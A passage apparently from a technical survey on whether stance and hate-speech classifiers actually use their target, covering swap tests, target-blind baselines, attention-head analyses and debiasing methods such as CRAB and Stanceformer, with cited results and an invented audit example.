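The result also suggests that a model's written reasoning may not match the steps it took. A model might explain its answer by writing that bananas are yellow and that the statement is therefore true. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first retrieved the right colour and then compared it with the stated colour. The heads seem to have checked directly whether the object and the stated colour went together.

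The method explains attention scores better than attention weights, which also depend on the scores at all the other positions. Researchers still have to inspect those other scores by hand. They also couldn't fully trace where the "correct answer" features came from, because part of the path ran through activity that their features didn't capture.

### When the attended word is irrelevant

Attention that looks meaningless on a heatmap can make sense when we examine the features involved. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied a Zambia feature to the position of "a". The later head responded to that feature rather than to the word "a" itself.

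When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was usually higher than that with other African countries, with a median of 0.27. This fits their broader finding that the head links places that don't belong together. They tested 185 made-up sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of the cities was actually foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

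Even so, they say this only partly explains the head, because many of its ordinary examples didn't fit the pattern. Another head did three unrelated things, including linking the two halves of a year and linking the parts of a long word. So an explanation of a head that is right for one prompt may be wrong for the next.

Other groups are looking for ways to explain attention scores with less computation. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that finds the signals behind a head's attention from a single run, without a substitute model. In all this work, researchers try to explain attention weights instead of using them as the explanation.

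### What a complete account needs

The banana example almost fully explains why a head attended to a position, what it copied and what later layers did with the copy. But it covers only a one-word answer to a short question. The chains of thought in *Thought Anchors* averaged more than 4,000 tokens, and each token is a separate prediction that involves its own set of heads and features.

In the tram example, suppose that the last sentence ("So the stance is against") attends strongly to the second ("The writer complains that it is late again"), and that blocking this link makes "against" less likely. The model may have inferred "against" from the complaint in the second sentence. Or it may have computed "against" while reading the prompt, stored that answer at the positions of the second sentence as it wrote it, and copied it back at the end. The attention weights and knockout results could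 be the same in both cases, and only the information passed from the second sentence to the last would show whether the written step was part of the reasoning.

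## Do text classifiers use the target they are asked about?

Anyone who can send texts to a classifier can test from its behaviour whether it uses its target. They change the target, or what the text says about the target, and check whether the label changes. Working out what an attention head copied, and how later layers used it, requires access to the model's internals and a lot of work.

### Three tests

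The simplest test is to hide the target. A researcher removes "the new tram line" from the question, or trains a second classifier, called a target-blind baseline, that never sees any targets. If hiding the targets barely lowers the score on a dataset, a classifier can do well on that dataset without them.

A more direct test is to swap the target, for example from the tram line to the bus drivers. A classifier that ignores its target will give the tram sentence the same label both times.

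But a classifier could pass the swap test without reading the text, if it had learned that people usually complain about trams and praise bus drivers. To rule this out, the researcher can keep the target and pair the tram sentence with another that uses almost the same words:

> The bus drivers are late again, but the new tram line has been wonderful.

For the tram line, the right label is now "for". The table shows how three kinds of classifier would respond.

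| What the classifier does | Swapped target | Paired texts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "against" whenever a text contains a complaint | Same label | Same label |
| Answers "against" for trams and "for" for bus drivers | Label changes | Same label |
| Works out what the text says about the target | Label changes | Label changes |

Two simple measures summarise the results:

wanted sensitivity = share of pairs in which the label changes, out of those in which it should

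unwanted sensitivity = share of pairs in which the label changes, out of those in which it should not

The second measure requires pairs of targets with the same correct label, such as "the new tram line" and "the new tramway", or "cyclists" and "pedestrians", which are both neutral for the tram sentence. A perfect classifier would score 100 per cent on the first measure and 0 on the second. One that picked among three labels at random would score 67 per cent on both, so neither figure is informative on its own. A classifier can also change its label to a wrong one, for example from "against" to "neutral" when the second label should be "for", so it helps to count the pairs in which both labels are correct.

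### Classifiers that never saw the target

Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, trained target-blind baselines on six collections of tweets. One version of BERT received only the tweet, and another received the tweet and the target. The largest collection, WT–WT, has 51,284 tweets about company mergers, labelled "support", "refute", "comment" or "unrelated". For the healthcare mergers, the researchers trained on three and tested on a fourth.

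The table shows F1 scores averaged over the labels. The second column is the score for always giving the most common label.

| Tweets about | Most common label | Without target | With target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare mergers | 0.151 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| An entertainment merger | 0.161 | 0.347 | 0.433 |
| Five social and political targets (SemEval 2016) | 0.243 | 0.675 | 0.695 |
| Pairs of politicians | 0.197 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
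| Rumours (2017) | 0.213 | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| Rumours (2019) | 0.223 | 0.577 | 0.604 |
| Encryption | 0.464 | 0.778 | 0.755 |

On the healthcare mergers, the classifier that was not shown the target came close to the human score of 0.736. *Stanceformer* (2024) later reported a similar result on SemEval 2016, where masking the targets lowered the performance of a model trained on tweets by only 1.6 per cent.

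Because a classifier without access to the target scored equally well, a high score on these datasets is no evidence that a classifier uses the target. The classifier with access may still have used it, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. The target clearly helped only with the entertainment merger, which involved a different industry than the training tweets.

### Why the text was enough

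One tweet in WT–WT reports that analysts think the Aetna–Humana deal is still probable and the Anthem–Cigna deal unlikely, so its label is "support" for one merger and "refute" for the other. Only 2 per cent of the tweets in WT–WT had labels for more than one target, as did 0.9 per cent of the texts in the collection about politicians and none in the other four. When each text appears with a single target, training rarely penalises a classifier for ignoring the target.

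The text also contains clues to the label. "Block" appeared in 21.8 per cent of the healthcare tweets labelled "refute", and words such as "approves" were typical of those labelled "support". In the 2019 rumour data, more than 75 per cent of the replies labelled "query" contained a question mark, compared with 11 per cent of the rest.

Sentiment is another clue to stance. Kaushal and colleagues found that average sentiment differed clearly between supporting and refuting tweets, although their published figures show the supporting tweets as more negative, so the scale appears to be reversed. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) had already found on the SemEval tweets that knowing a tweet's sentiment helps to classify its stance but isn't sufficient.

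Kaushal and colleagues built a new dataset of 111,596 tweet–target pairs to remove these clues. They added negated versions of the mergers as targets, so that a tweet supporting a merger refutes its negation. They also paired tweets with mergers the tweets didn't mention, labelling these pairs "unrelated". The target-blind classifier's average score on healthcare mergers fell to 0.26, barely above the 0.22 for guessing, while the classifier that saw the target scored 0.51.

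So the same kind of model did learn to use the target when its training data required it. How well it learned is less clear, because a classifier can label many of the added pairs correctly just by noticing that the tweet doesn't mention the companies in question. That is much easier than working out which of two targets a complaint is about.

### Texts that don't need a target

Ignoring the target isn't always a mistake. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, studied replies to rumours on Twitter, where the target is the rumour in the original tweet. Two annotators read only the replies and judged whether they needed the original tweets to infer the stance. In the test data, they judged the original tweet unnecessary for 72 per cent of the denials, which often said something like "Fake news", but for only 13 per cent of the supporting replies.

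Li and Scarton then scored classifiers separately on the two kinds of reply, using a measure from 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to support and denial:

| Classifier | Replies that need the target | Replies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, reply only | 0.346 | 0.749 |
| BERTweet, reply and original tweet | 0.329 | 0.635 |
| LLaMA-based chat model, reply only | 0.227 | 0.319 |
| LLaMA-based chat model, reply and original tweet | 0.318 | 0.685 |

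The target-blind version of BERTweet did well because many replies are clear on their own. But the version that saw the original tweet did no better overall on the replies that needed it. When Li and Scarton replaced the original tweet with one about another rumour, 83 per cent of this version's "deny" labels on those replies stayed the same. Most should have changed, because a denial of one rumour is usually irrelevant to another. Only 54 per cent of its "support" labels stayed the same, so they depended more on the target.

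To fix this, they made the easy replies count for less in training. If a target-blind classifier gave the right label a probability of 0.9, the reply got a weight of only 0.1. On replies that needed the target, this change and a redesigned classifier together raised the score to 0.396, better than any model in the table but still low.

### Subtracting the effect of the text

Another remedy corrects the prediction without changing the training examples. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (Yuan, Zhao and Qin, 2022) starts with a tweet that mocks Hillary Clinton's claims of transparency. BERT labelled it "against" when the target was Clinton, and also when the target was the feminist movement or atheism, neither of which the tweet mentions.

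Their method, CRAB, estimates what the classifier would predict from the text alone and subtracts it:

corrected score = score(text, target) − score(text alone)

Suppose a classifier reads the tram sentence with the bus drivers as the target (these figures are invented):

| Label | Text and target | Text alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.4 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Against | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
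| Neutral | −1.8 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

Without the correction, the classifier predicts "against" because the sentence contains a complaint. The correction changes the prediction to "for", the label whose score rose the most when the target was added.

Yuan and colleagues tested CRAB on the SemEval tweets and on harder versions of the task. The table shows the average F1 for "favour" and "against", in per cent.

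| Test set | BERT, text only | BERT, text and target | CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.8 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Target replaced with another | 32.0 | 47.1 | 56.9 |
| A target not in the training data (Donald Trump) | 11.4 | 28.1 | 40.8 |
| Target negated | 17.6 | 17.4 | 18.0 |

The three classifiers score almost equally on the original test set but differ by up to 25 points when the targets are replaced. An earlier model that also learned to judge whether a text mentions the target, and whether it takes any stance on it, scored 59.7 on the replaced targets, higher than CRAB.

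None of the methods could handle negated targets. We would expect scores this low if the classifiers ignored the negation, because they would then give many texts the opposite of the right label.

Yuan and colleagues also found a shortcut in the targets. In the training data, 59 per cent of the tweets about atheism were against it, but only 4 per cent of those about climate change were against that target. Giving every tweet the most common label for its target scored 67 per cent. The text alone and the target alone were each almost as good as both together, so a classifier could do well on this dataset without relating a tweet to its target. CRAB subtracts only the effect of the text, so it could still use the target shortcut.

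### Hiding the target from a large language model

A large language model can classify stance from instructions, without training on labelled examples from the dataset, so it has less opportunity to learn that dataset's shortcuts. Hiding the target should therefore reduce its performance more than that of a classifier trained on the dataset.

Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, gave eight models the SemEval tweets with and without the target. Average accuracy was 44 per cent without the target and 57 per cent with it, a gain of 13 points. Kaushal and colleagues' trained classifier gained 3 points on the same collection. Part of the 13-point gain may come from the wording, because the prompt with the target also explained that the text was a social media post expressing an opinion.

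The target didn't help everywhere. On news articles, average accuracy was 40 per cent without it and 41 per cent with it. When Ng and colleagues changed how they named politicians, for instance by giving only the party, more ambiguous targets led to lower accuracy.

Newer models are better at the task. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares general models with Jev, a specialised model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. The comparison uses VAST, a collection of English texts, and ZS-CSD, a collection of Chinese conversations in which a reply's stance can depend on earlier messages. The table shows three of the paper's five prompted models.

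| Model | F1 on VAST | F1 on ZS-CSD | "For" and "against" confused on ZS-CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | 373 times |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 35 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 101 times |

Jev matched GPT-5.6 on single texts at about a fiftieth of the cost. In conversations, however, it confused "for" with "against" in 14 per cent of all test items, compared with 1.4 per cent for GPT-5.6. This is probably because someone who disagrees with a critic of the tram line supports it, so a model that relies only on the disagreement will mistake support for opposition. All the models also did worse when the target was a claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6's score fell from 78.0 to 70.7, and Li and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they can contain negations and conditions.

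Every model in this comparison received the target, so the scores don't show how much of the performance on VAST depends on it. The results on the conversations are stronger evidence, because none of their test targets appeared in the training data and the general models weren't trained on the task. GPT-5.6 therefore couldn't have learned the usual label for each target from that dataset.

### Reversed labels

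A classifier usually does more harm by confusing "for" with "against" than by wrongly answering "neutral". Suppose that 70 of 100 posts oppose a tram line and 30 support it. If the classifier labels 20 of the opposing posts "neutral", the count is 50 against and 30 for, and the public still seems to oppose the line. If it labels those 20 posts "for", the count is 50 each, and the public seems evenly split. Its accuracy is 80 per cent in both cases.

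*Beyond Ideological Similarity* (Chatterjee and Bauer, 2026) measures a reversal rate, which is the share of texts with a "for" or "against" label that a classifier gives the opposite label. On SemEval targets from the training data, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had a reversal rate of 18.6 per cent. One tweet complained that people fail to understand feminism even when someone explains it calmly. The tweet supports feminism, but RoBERTa labelled it "against", which is the kind of mistake a classifier relying on tone would make.

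Adding training on the themes and tone of news articles to other training on political news raised the average F1 on these targets from 70.3 to 71.5. But the share of "against" tweets that the classifier labelled "for" also rose, from 12.8 to 15.2 per cent. An analyst measuring opposition to a policy might reasonably prefer the classifier with the lower F1.

A low reversal rate can be misleading, because a classifier can avoid reversals by answering "none" most of the time. When the target was Donald Trump, who wasn't a target in the training data, RoBERTa's reversal rate fell to 9.8 per cent, but its F1 was only 19.9. The reversal rate should therefore be read alongside another measure, such as F1.

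Large language models can make both kinds of error. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) scored text–target pairs from 0 to 1 for how much inference they require, for example because the text doesn't name the target or expresses its stance indirectly. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, handled SemEval tweets at different score levels.

| Inference required | Answered "against" | Answered "none" | Correct |
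|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 61.1% | 1.2% | 85.8% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 66.8% | 29.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 23.4% | 75.0% | 37.5% |

The model's mistakes were mostly unwarranted "against" labels on easier tweets and unwarranted "none" labels on the hardest ones. Niu and Zhang tried 15 remedies on the hardest tweets, including step-by-step reasoning, looking up information and debates between models. These often reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

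The stronger GPT-4o had the same problem and answered "none" to the hardest tweets even more often. The tram sentence names both targets, so a swap test built from similar sentences could make these models look better than they are. A fairer test would include texts such as "Forty minutes at the stop again, and I voted for this", which opposes the tram line without naming it.

### When the label should stay the same

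High wanted sensitivity is no use if the label also changes when it shouldn't. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, tested this by putting the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences, in six languages, and asking seven language models for the sentiment towards the named person. The sentiment should be the same whoever is named, as in a sentence saying that the person "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". They excluded sentences that a new name would make false, such as those that mention "US President Donald Trump".

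For each sentence, they calculated the entropy H of the labels across all the names, then averaged over the m sentences:

inconsistency = (1/m) Σᵢ H(Yᵢ)

Yᵢ is the set of labels for sentence i. Entropy is 0 if every name gets the same label, about 0.47 bits if 90 per cent of the names get "neutral" and 10 per cent get "negative", and about 1.58 bits if the three labels are equally common.

All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. The models tended to favour politicians on the left and in the centre over those on the right and far right. Larger models were more accurate but had stronger political biases, so better benchmark performance doesn't imply less unwanted sensitivity. Replacing the politicians' names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency and usually improved accuracy slightly. But some inconsistency remained, so knowledge of the real politicians can't explain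 all of it.

It is sometimes unclear whether a name should affect the label. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), four models labelled 200 Austrian policy statements on immigration as positive, negative or neutral, with and without a party's name. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 percentage points more likely, and naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 points more likely.

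One of the statements promises a "modern and objective immigration policy". This is vague, so a reader could reasonably use the party's name to interpret it. The name should have no effect on a statement that plainly promises to admit fewer migrants. Vallejo Vera and Driggers acknowledge that the models use party names as context, as people do. However, the human coders in the original experiment changed their labels only for the Greens and the Freedom Party, while the models also changed theirs for the two centrist parties. A test would need to report results for vague and explicit statements separately to distinguish the use of context from bias.

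Hiding political targets raises the same difficulty. *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?* (Maab, Hassan and Haider, March 2026) replaced the targets in news sentences with pronouns or vague phrases, such as "they" or "the movement" for "Black Lives Matter". At least one of these replacements changed Qwen-14B's left, centre or right label for 24.7 per cent of the sentences, but changed its label for whether a sentence was biased for only 4.4 per cent.

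The second figure is weak evidence that judgements of bias are stable, although Maab and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. Qwen-14B found 99 per cent of the biased sentences, but only 53 per cent of the sentences it labelled biased really were, so it must have labelled about 92 per cent of all the sentences biased. A classifier that nearly always gives the same label will seem stable whatever anyone changes. The 24.7 per cent isn't all unwanted sensitivity, because "they are a cult" has no clear political leaning until the reader knows who "they" are.

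People's labels can also depend on a shortcut, in which case the question is whether a model depends on it more. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, estimated how far an article's sentiment towards a topic affects whether annotators label the article left, centre or right. More positive sentiment towards Donald Trump moved the label to the right for every annotator. One full category counts as 1:

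| Annotator | Estimated effect of more positive sentiment towards Trump |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini after training on expert labels | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.255 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 |

The untrained models relied on sentiment about twice as much as the experts did. An article can praise Trump's handling of one issue without being right-wing, so these models would probably mislabel such articles more often than the experts would. The estimates come from existing articles rather than altered ones, and the effect for humans narrowly missed statistical significance. Llama supplied the sentiment scores for the whole study, which may have inflated the effect measured for Llama, but this can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini.

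### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity in hate-speech classifiers

Hate-speech classifiers need to be sensitive to a target even though nobody asks them about one, because most definitions depend on whom a statement attacks. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, tested a classifier built on NV-Embed, a language model that turns texts into vectors. They gave it the sentence "... are stupid" with different subjects and recorded the probability of hate speech. Whether the differences are justified depends on which groups a definition protects:

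| Subject | Score | Hate speech if the definition protects all races, religions and sexualities? | Hate speech if it protects only minorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.41 | Only if the context names such a group | Only if the context names such a group |
| White people | 0.53 | Yes | No |
| Gay | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| Black people | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| Muslims | 0.68 | Yes | Yes |
| Jews | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |

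Either definition justifies a lower score for "They", because it could refer to a football team. A classifier that gave "They" and "Jews" the same score would be failing at its task. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would label every sentence except the one about "They" as hate speech, as the broader definition requires.

The gap between the scores for white people and Black people is harder to judge. A definition that protects people of every race equally gives no reason for the gap. One that protects only minorities in the United States or Europe would explain it, but would also require the score for white people to be below the threshold, and that score is 0.53, which is above it. The scores therefore fit neither definition perfectly. A definition that required a threat or dehumanising language, rather than an insult, could exclude all six sentences.

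Neither definition in the table explains why "Gay" scored 0.14 less than "Jews". The scores estimate probability, not how serious an insult is, so a difference between two groups with the same protection matters mainly when it changes the label. A moderator who raised the threshold to 0.6 to avoid false alarms would remove the insult to Jews and keep the one to gay people. However, "Gay are stupid" is ungrammatical, which might have affected its score, and one sentence per group is not enough to measure a general bias.

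The list also includes no groups that such definitions leave out, like bus drivers. If "Bus drivers are stupid" scored 0.65, the classifier would be responding to insults against any named group, and its low score for "They" would not show that it had learned which groups the definition covers.

Harmless texts give clearer evidence of unwanted sensitivity. Cheremetiev and colleagues found that the classifier tended to label harmless tweets about Jewish people or immigration as hate speech, though they fit no reasonable definition of it. The tweets came from the accounts of US extremist groups, where much of the hate speech targets minorities, so a group's name can help predict the label, as the word "block" did in the tweets about mergers.

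## Can attention show whether a classifier uses its target?

A swap test measures target sensitivity from a classifier's labels, while an attention reading measures how much its heads attend to the target's words. Either measure can be high while the other is low, so an attention reading can't replace a swap test, even though it takes much less work. An auditor can record attention in a single run, without building pairs of texts and targets.

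### Four combinations

Suppose a classifier reads the tram sentence, then "What is the writer's stance towards the new tram line?", then "Answer:". For simplicity, one head in the last layer determines the label. The table shows four such classifiers, with invented numbers. Each effect is how much a position would change the score for "against" if the head put all its attention weight on it. The first figure is for a question about the tram line and the second for a question about the bus drivers.

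| Classifier | Weight on the target | Effect of the target's position | Weight on the question mark | Effect of the question mark | Score for "against" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +2, −2 | 0.1 | 0, 0 | +1.2, −1.2 |
| B | 0.6 | +2, +2 | 0.1 | 0, 0 | +1.2, +1.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.6 | +2, −2 | +1.2, −1.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.6 | +2, +2 | +1.2, +1.2 |

A and B have identical heatmaps, but only A's label changes with the target. The same is true of C and D. Attention weights don't show what a head copies, so this head's weights can't distinguish A from B however many texts the auditor records. Comparing heatmaps before and after a swap doesn't help either, because B moves its 0.6 from "tram line" to "bus drivers" when the question changes, just as A does.

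Each of these combinations could arise in a real model. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found something close to A in Pythia-2.8b. They gave it stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both get an invitation. The story ends with "John feels very", and the right next word depends on which person the last sentence names. Some heads copied information from the phrase about John's tastes to the later "John", and other heads then read it from there.

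A classifier can also store the wrong information at its target's name, which would produce B. Tigges and colleagues found that in short film reviews ending with "This movie is", GPT-2 small stored the review's sentiment at the word "movie" and read it back from there. A stance classifier could similarly store the tone of the whole tram sentence at "tram line", or at "bus drivers" when the question names them. It would then attend heavily to its target but give both targets the same label.

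Attention can also signal the label through the choice of token, regardless of what the token means. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) describes classifiers that put more than half of their attention on four meaningless tokens, "A" to "D", which appeared in every text. One type of classifier put up to 68 per cent of its attention on "A" in positive texts, and 93 per cent on the other three in negative texts. The choice of token revealed the label, so heavy attention to a target's name does not necessarily mean that the classifier used the name's meaning.

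C can arise when punctuation holds the information. In the party stories, the heads that gathered information about John's tastes attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about him. Tigges and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed and changed what the heads copied. Changing only what they copied from the commas reduced the model's preference for the right word by 37 per cent, and changing what they copied from the rest of the phrases reduced it by 38 per cent. When 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase, the full stops mattered 1.15 times as much as the phrases themselves. A question mark could similarly hold information about a target.

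Ordinary test sets can fail to reveal D, the classifier that ignores its target. In *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied a related task, judging the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or restaurant. They wrote new examples that separate the sentiment towards that aspect from the sentiment towards the others. On these examples, the accuracy of the nine models they tested fell by up to 70 per cent.

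### Boosting attention to the target

If classifiers neglect their targets, one remedy is to make them attend to the targets more. *Stanceformer* does this by adding a matrix M to the attention scores:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + αM) V

M is 1 where the reading token and the token it reads from both belong to the target, and 0 elsewhere. The number α sets the size of the boost. The researchers chose α from ten values between 0.1 and 1 for each model and dataset, and used the boost in both training and testing.

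BERTweet, a version of BERT trained on tweets, was the model that lost 1.6 points when the targets were masked, as mentioned earlier. The boost raised its F1 by slightly more, from 64.23 to 66.01. The table shows this result and others, including three on P-Stance, a collection of tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders.

| Model and dataset | F1 without the boost | F1 with the boost |
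|---|---|---|
| BERT, SemEval | 61.31 | 62.38 |
| BERTweet, SemEval | 64.23 | 66.01 |
| BERTweet, P-Stance | 79.36 | 80.59 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, SemEval | 47.81 | 48.29 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, P-Stance | 68.51 | 75.02 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13b, P-Stance | 72.31 | 75.65 |

The average rose for every model and dataset, but the largest gains are the least reliable. The BERT figures are averages of three runs, while each Llama figure comes from a single run, and according to the paper, large models' scores vary a lot between runs. Ordinary fine-tuning often helped the Llama models a lot, but two of the largest gains from the boost came where fine-tuning had barely helped or had hurt. It had raised Llama-2-7b's score on P-Stance only from 68.25 to 68.51, and had lowered Llama-2-13b's score on VAST from 43.9 to 41.6. With the boost, the VAST score reached 54.4. Up to 15 per cent of the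 Llama models' outputs were refusals or unusable text, so part of a gain could come from more usable answers.

The effect also varied by target. On tweets about Covid-19, the boost raised one model's F1 for stay-at-home orders by 4.3 points and lowered its F1 for school closures by 5.1 points.

A bigger problem is that the boost applies only when one of the target's tokens attends to another, such as when "Clinton" attends to "Hillary". It doesn't increase attention to the target from the tweet's words or from the position that produces the label. Because each token's attention weights sum to 1, the boost also makes the target's tokens attend slightly less to the tweet. With BERTweet's α of 0.5, a target token that put 0.10 of its weight on the target would put 0.155 there after the boost, and its weight on everything else would fall from 0.90 to 0.845.

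We can therefore learn very little from the gains about attention from text to target. The boost may help a model combine "legalization", "of" and "abortion" into one concept, which then reaches the tweet's words through ordinary attention. Or it may just change how the model trains, since all the other weights can adapt to it. To find out whether the boosted links themselves matter, a researcher would have to switch the boost off in a trained model, or give an equal boost to links among other words.

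Masking the targets could have shown whether the boosted model relies more on its target, but the paper reports that experiment only for the ordinary models. The only direct check uses LIME, an attribution method that hides words and fits a simple model to the changes in output. On one tweet, the score for "clinton" rose from 0.06 to 0.10 and the score for "hillary" stayed at 0.07. The paper gives four such examples, too few to establish that the boosted model is more sensitive to its target.

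### Attending less to the target's name

In one comparison, the classifier that performed better on a new target attended less to that target's name. In *Unseen Target Stance Detection with Adversarial Domain Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent classifiers on tweets about atheism, climate change, feminism and abortion, and tested them on tweets about Donald Trump.

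They trained one version normally. For the second, they added classifiers that tried to identify which training target a tweet was about, and trained the main model to make them fail. This was meant to make the model rely on words like "support", so that what it learned from "I support abortion" would also apply to "I support Hillary". The second version scored an F1 of 0.519 on the Trump tweets, compared with 0.484 for the first.

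In the published heatmaps, the first version highlights "Donald" and "Trump", while the better one highlights words such as "leader", "President" and "dumb". An auditor who took attention to the target's name as a sign that a classifier uses its target would have preferred the worse classifier.

This is a useful counterexample, but it rests on a few heatmaps. Wang and colleagues selected sentences that the better version had classified correctly, and they don't report how much attention the name received across the test set. In another example, the better version attended to sensible words but still predicted the wrong label, because it lacked information about how Trump and the broadcaster NBC were connected.

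The heatmaps also can't show how either version used the target it was given. Attention in these models covers only the words of the tweet. The target is a separate input that affects how the weights are calculated and the starting state of the network that reads the tweet. Such a model could depend entirely on its target while putting no weight on the target's name. Every test tweet had Trump as its target, so the F1 scores measure how well the models handled tweets about him, but not whether their labels would change for a different target.

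### Heads that choose a label from a name

Attention is more informative when researchers also measure what the attention heads output. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* for a shortcut they had planted. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding one actor's name to some positive reviews and another's to some negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, but adding the actor associated with the opposite label to a test review lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average.

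To find the cause, they replaced the planted name with a neutral one and copied the resulting internal states, one component at a time, into a run with the planted name. A few heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effect. These heads attended more to the planted names than to random ones, and the information they copied favoured one label. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its internal state at a name contains no information about the words after it. If a negative review says "I dozed off" after the name, a head that takes its label from the name does so without using those words.

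Their method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), scores each token by adding up its contributions through the heads that most affect the label:

HTA(token) = Σ attention weight × label effect

The label effect is how much the head would favour one label over the other if it put all its weight on that token. In tests, HTA separated planted names from random ones more widely than LIME or integrated gradients did. HTA needs one run of the model, while LIME needs at least a thousand.

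Eshuijs and colleagues then switched the heads off. The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. Going by their figures, the improvement was uneven, with the loss falling from about 20 points to 1 for positive reviews with the "bad" actor but from 41 to 11 for negative reviews with the "good" one. They don't report what happens when they switch off the same number of random heads, but general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation because accuracy on the original reviews barely changed.

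A stance classifier can take a shortcut by predicting the label from the target alone. A head that attends to "tram line" and always outputs "against" would produce high attention to the target, and the label might well change when the target changes to the bus drivers. This classifier would look like A in the table above, even though it ignores the text. In a model like GPT-2, HTA could expose the shortcut if the auditor puts the question before the text. The target's position then can't contain any information from the text, so if that position has a strong effect on the label, the effect must come from the question alone.

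When the question comes after the text, a high score is ambiguous. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that a model may compute the label from the whole sentence and store it at a full stop. HTA would then give the full stop a high score, although it had nothing to do with the decision.

### Tracing the effect of grammatical form

A label can also change because of how a sentence is built. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four Gemma and Qwen models to rate their agreement with up to 239 policy statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Rating their own agreement is a different task from labelling the stance of someone else's text. The researchers rewrote each statement in up to six ways. Two reversed its meaning, and four kept the meaning but changed the grammar, for example by making it passive or starting it with "It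 is...".

A rating counted as a flip when it went the wrong way, such as from agreement to disagreement after a rewrite with the same meaning. Flips occurred in 0 to 27 per cent of the pairs in which both ratings were clear, depending on the model and rewrite. Rewrites that reversed the meaning caused the most flips. The larger models flipped less, partly because they were more often neutral or undecided.

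To trace these changes, they copied an internal state from the run with the original statement into the run with the rewritten one, always at the last position. They measured how much of the change this undid:

restoration = 1 − distance after copying / distance before

The distance is between the two sets of probabilities for the ratings 1 to 7. A score of 1 means that copying fully restored the original ratings. Copying the whole output of a middle or late layer restored the ratings best, and copying only the attention output or only the feed-forward output was much less effective.

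This is partly a result of the design. A layer's output includes everything earlier layers added to the residual stream, so copying the last layer's output at the last position must restore the answer. Huang and colleagues say their method finds places where copying is enough to restore a rating, not where the change began. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect one layer's attention to account for a stance. It also means a swap test should keep the grammar fixed; otherwise, a change of label might come from the wording instead of the target.

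### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a classifier with 672 attention heads uses its targets in posts about local transport. All numbers in this example are invented, except those from a named paper.

**Behaviour.** The auditor starts with 200 sentences like the tram sentence, each with two targets that need different labels. The classifier gets both labels right for 150 of them. It also gets both right for 140 of 200 pairs of texts that keep the target but swap the opinions, so it isn't just giving each target its usual label. When the auditor changes only the wording of the target, such as to "the new tramway", the label changes in 8 of 100 cases. These results show that the classifier uses its target in these texts. The auditor uses the remaining steps to find out how.

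On the first 100 sentences, the auditor measures what share of the last position's attention each head puts on the target's words, excluding the sink and comparing phrases of equal length, then picks the 12 heads with the highest shares. These heads are only candidates for a closer look. This method would miss a head like the one in C, so the auditor could add heads that HTA selects.

**Knockout.** On the other 100 sentences, the auditor blocks those 12 heads from attending to the target's words, then repeats the test with two kinds of control.

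| What the auditor blocks | Sentences with both labels right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 |
| The 12 chosen heads, from the target's words | 41 |
| 12 random heads in the same layers, from the target's words (20 different sets) | 70 to 76 |
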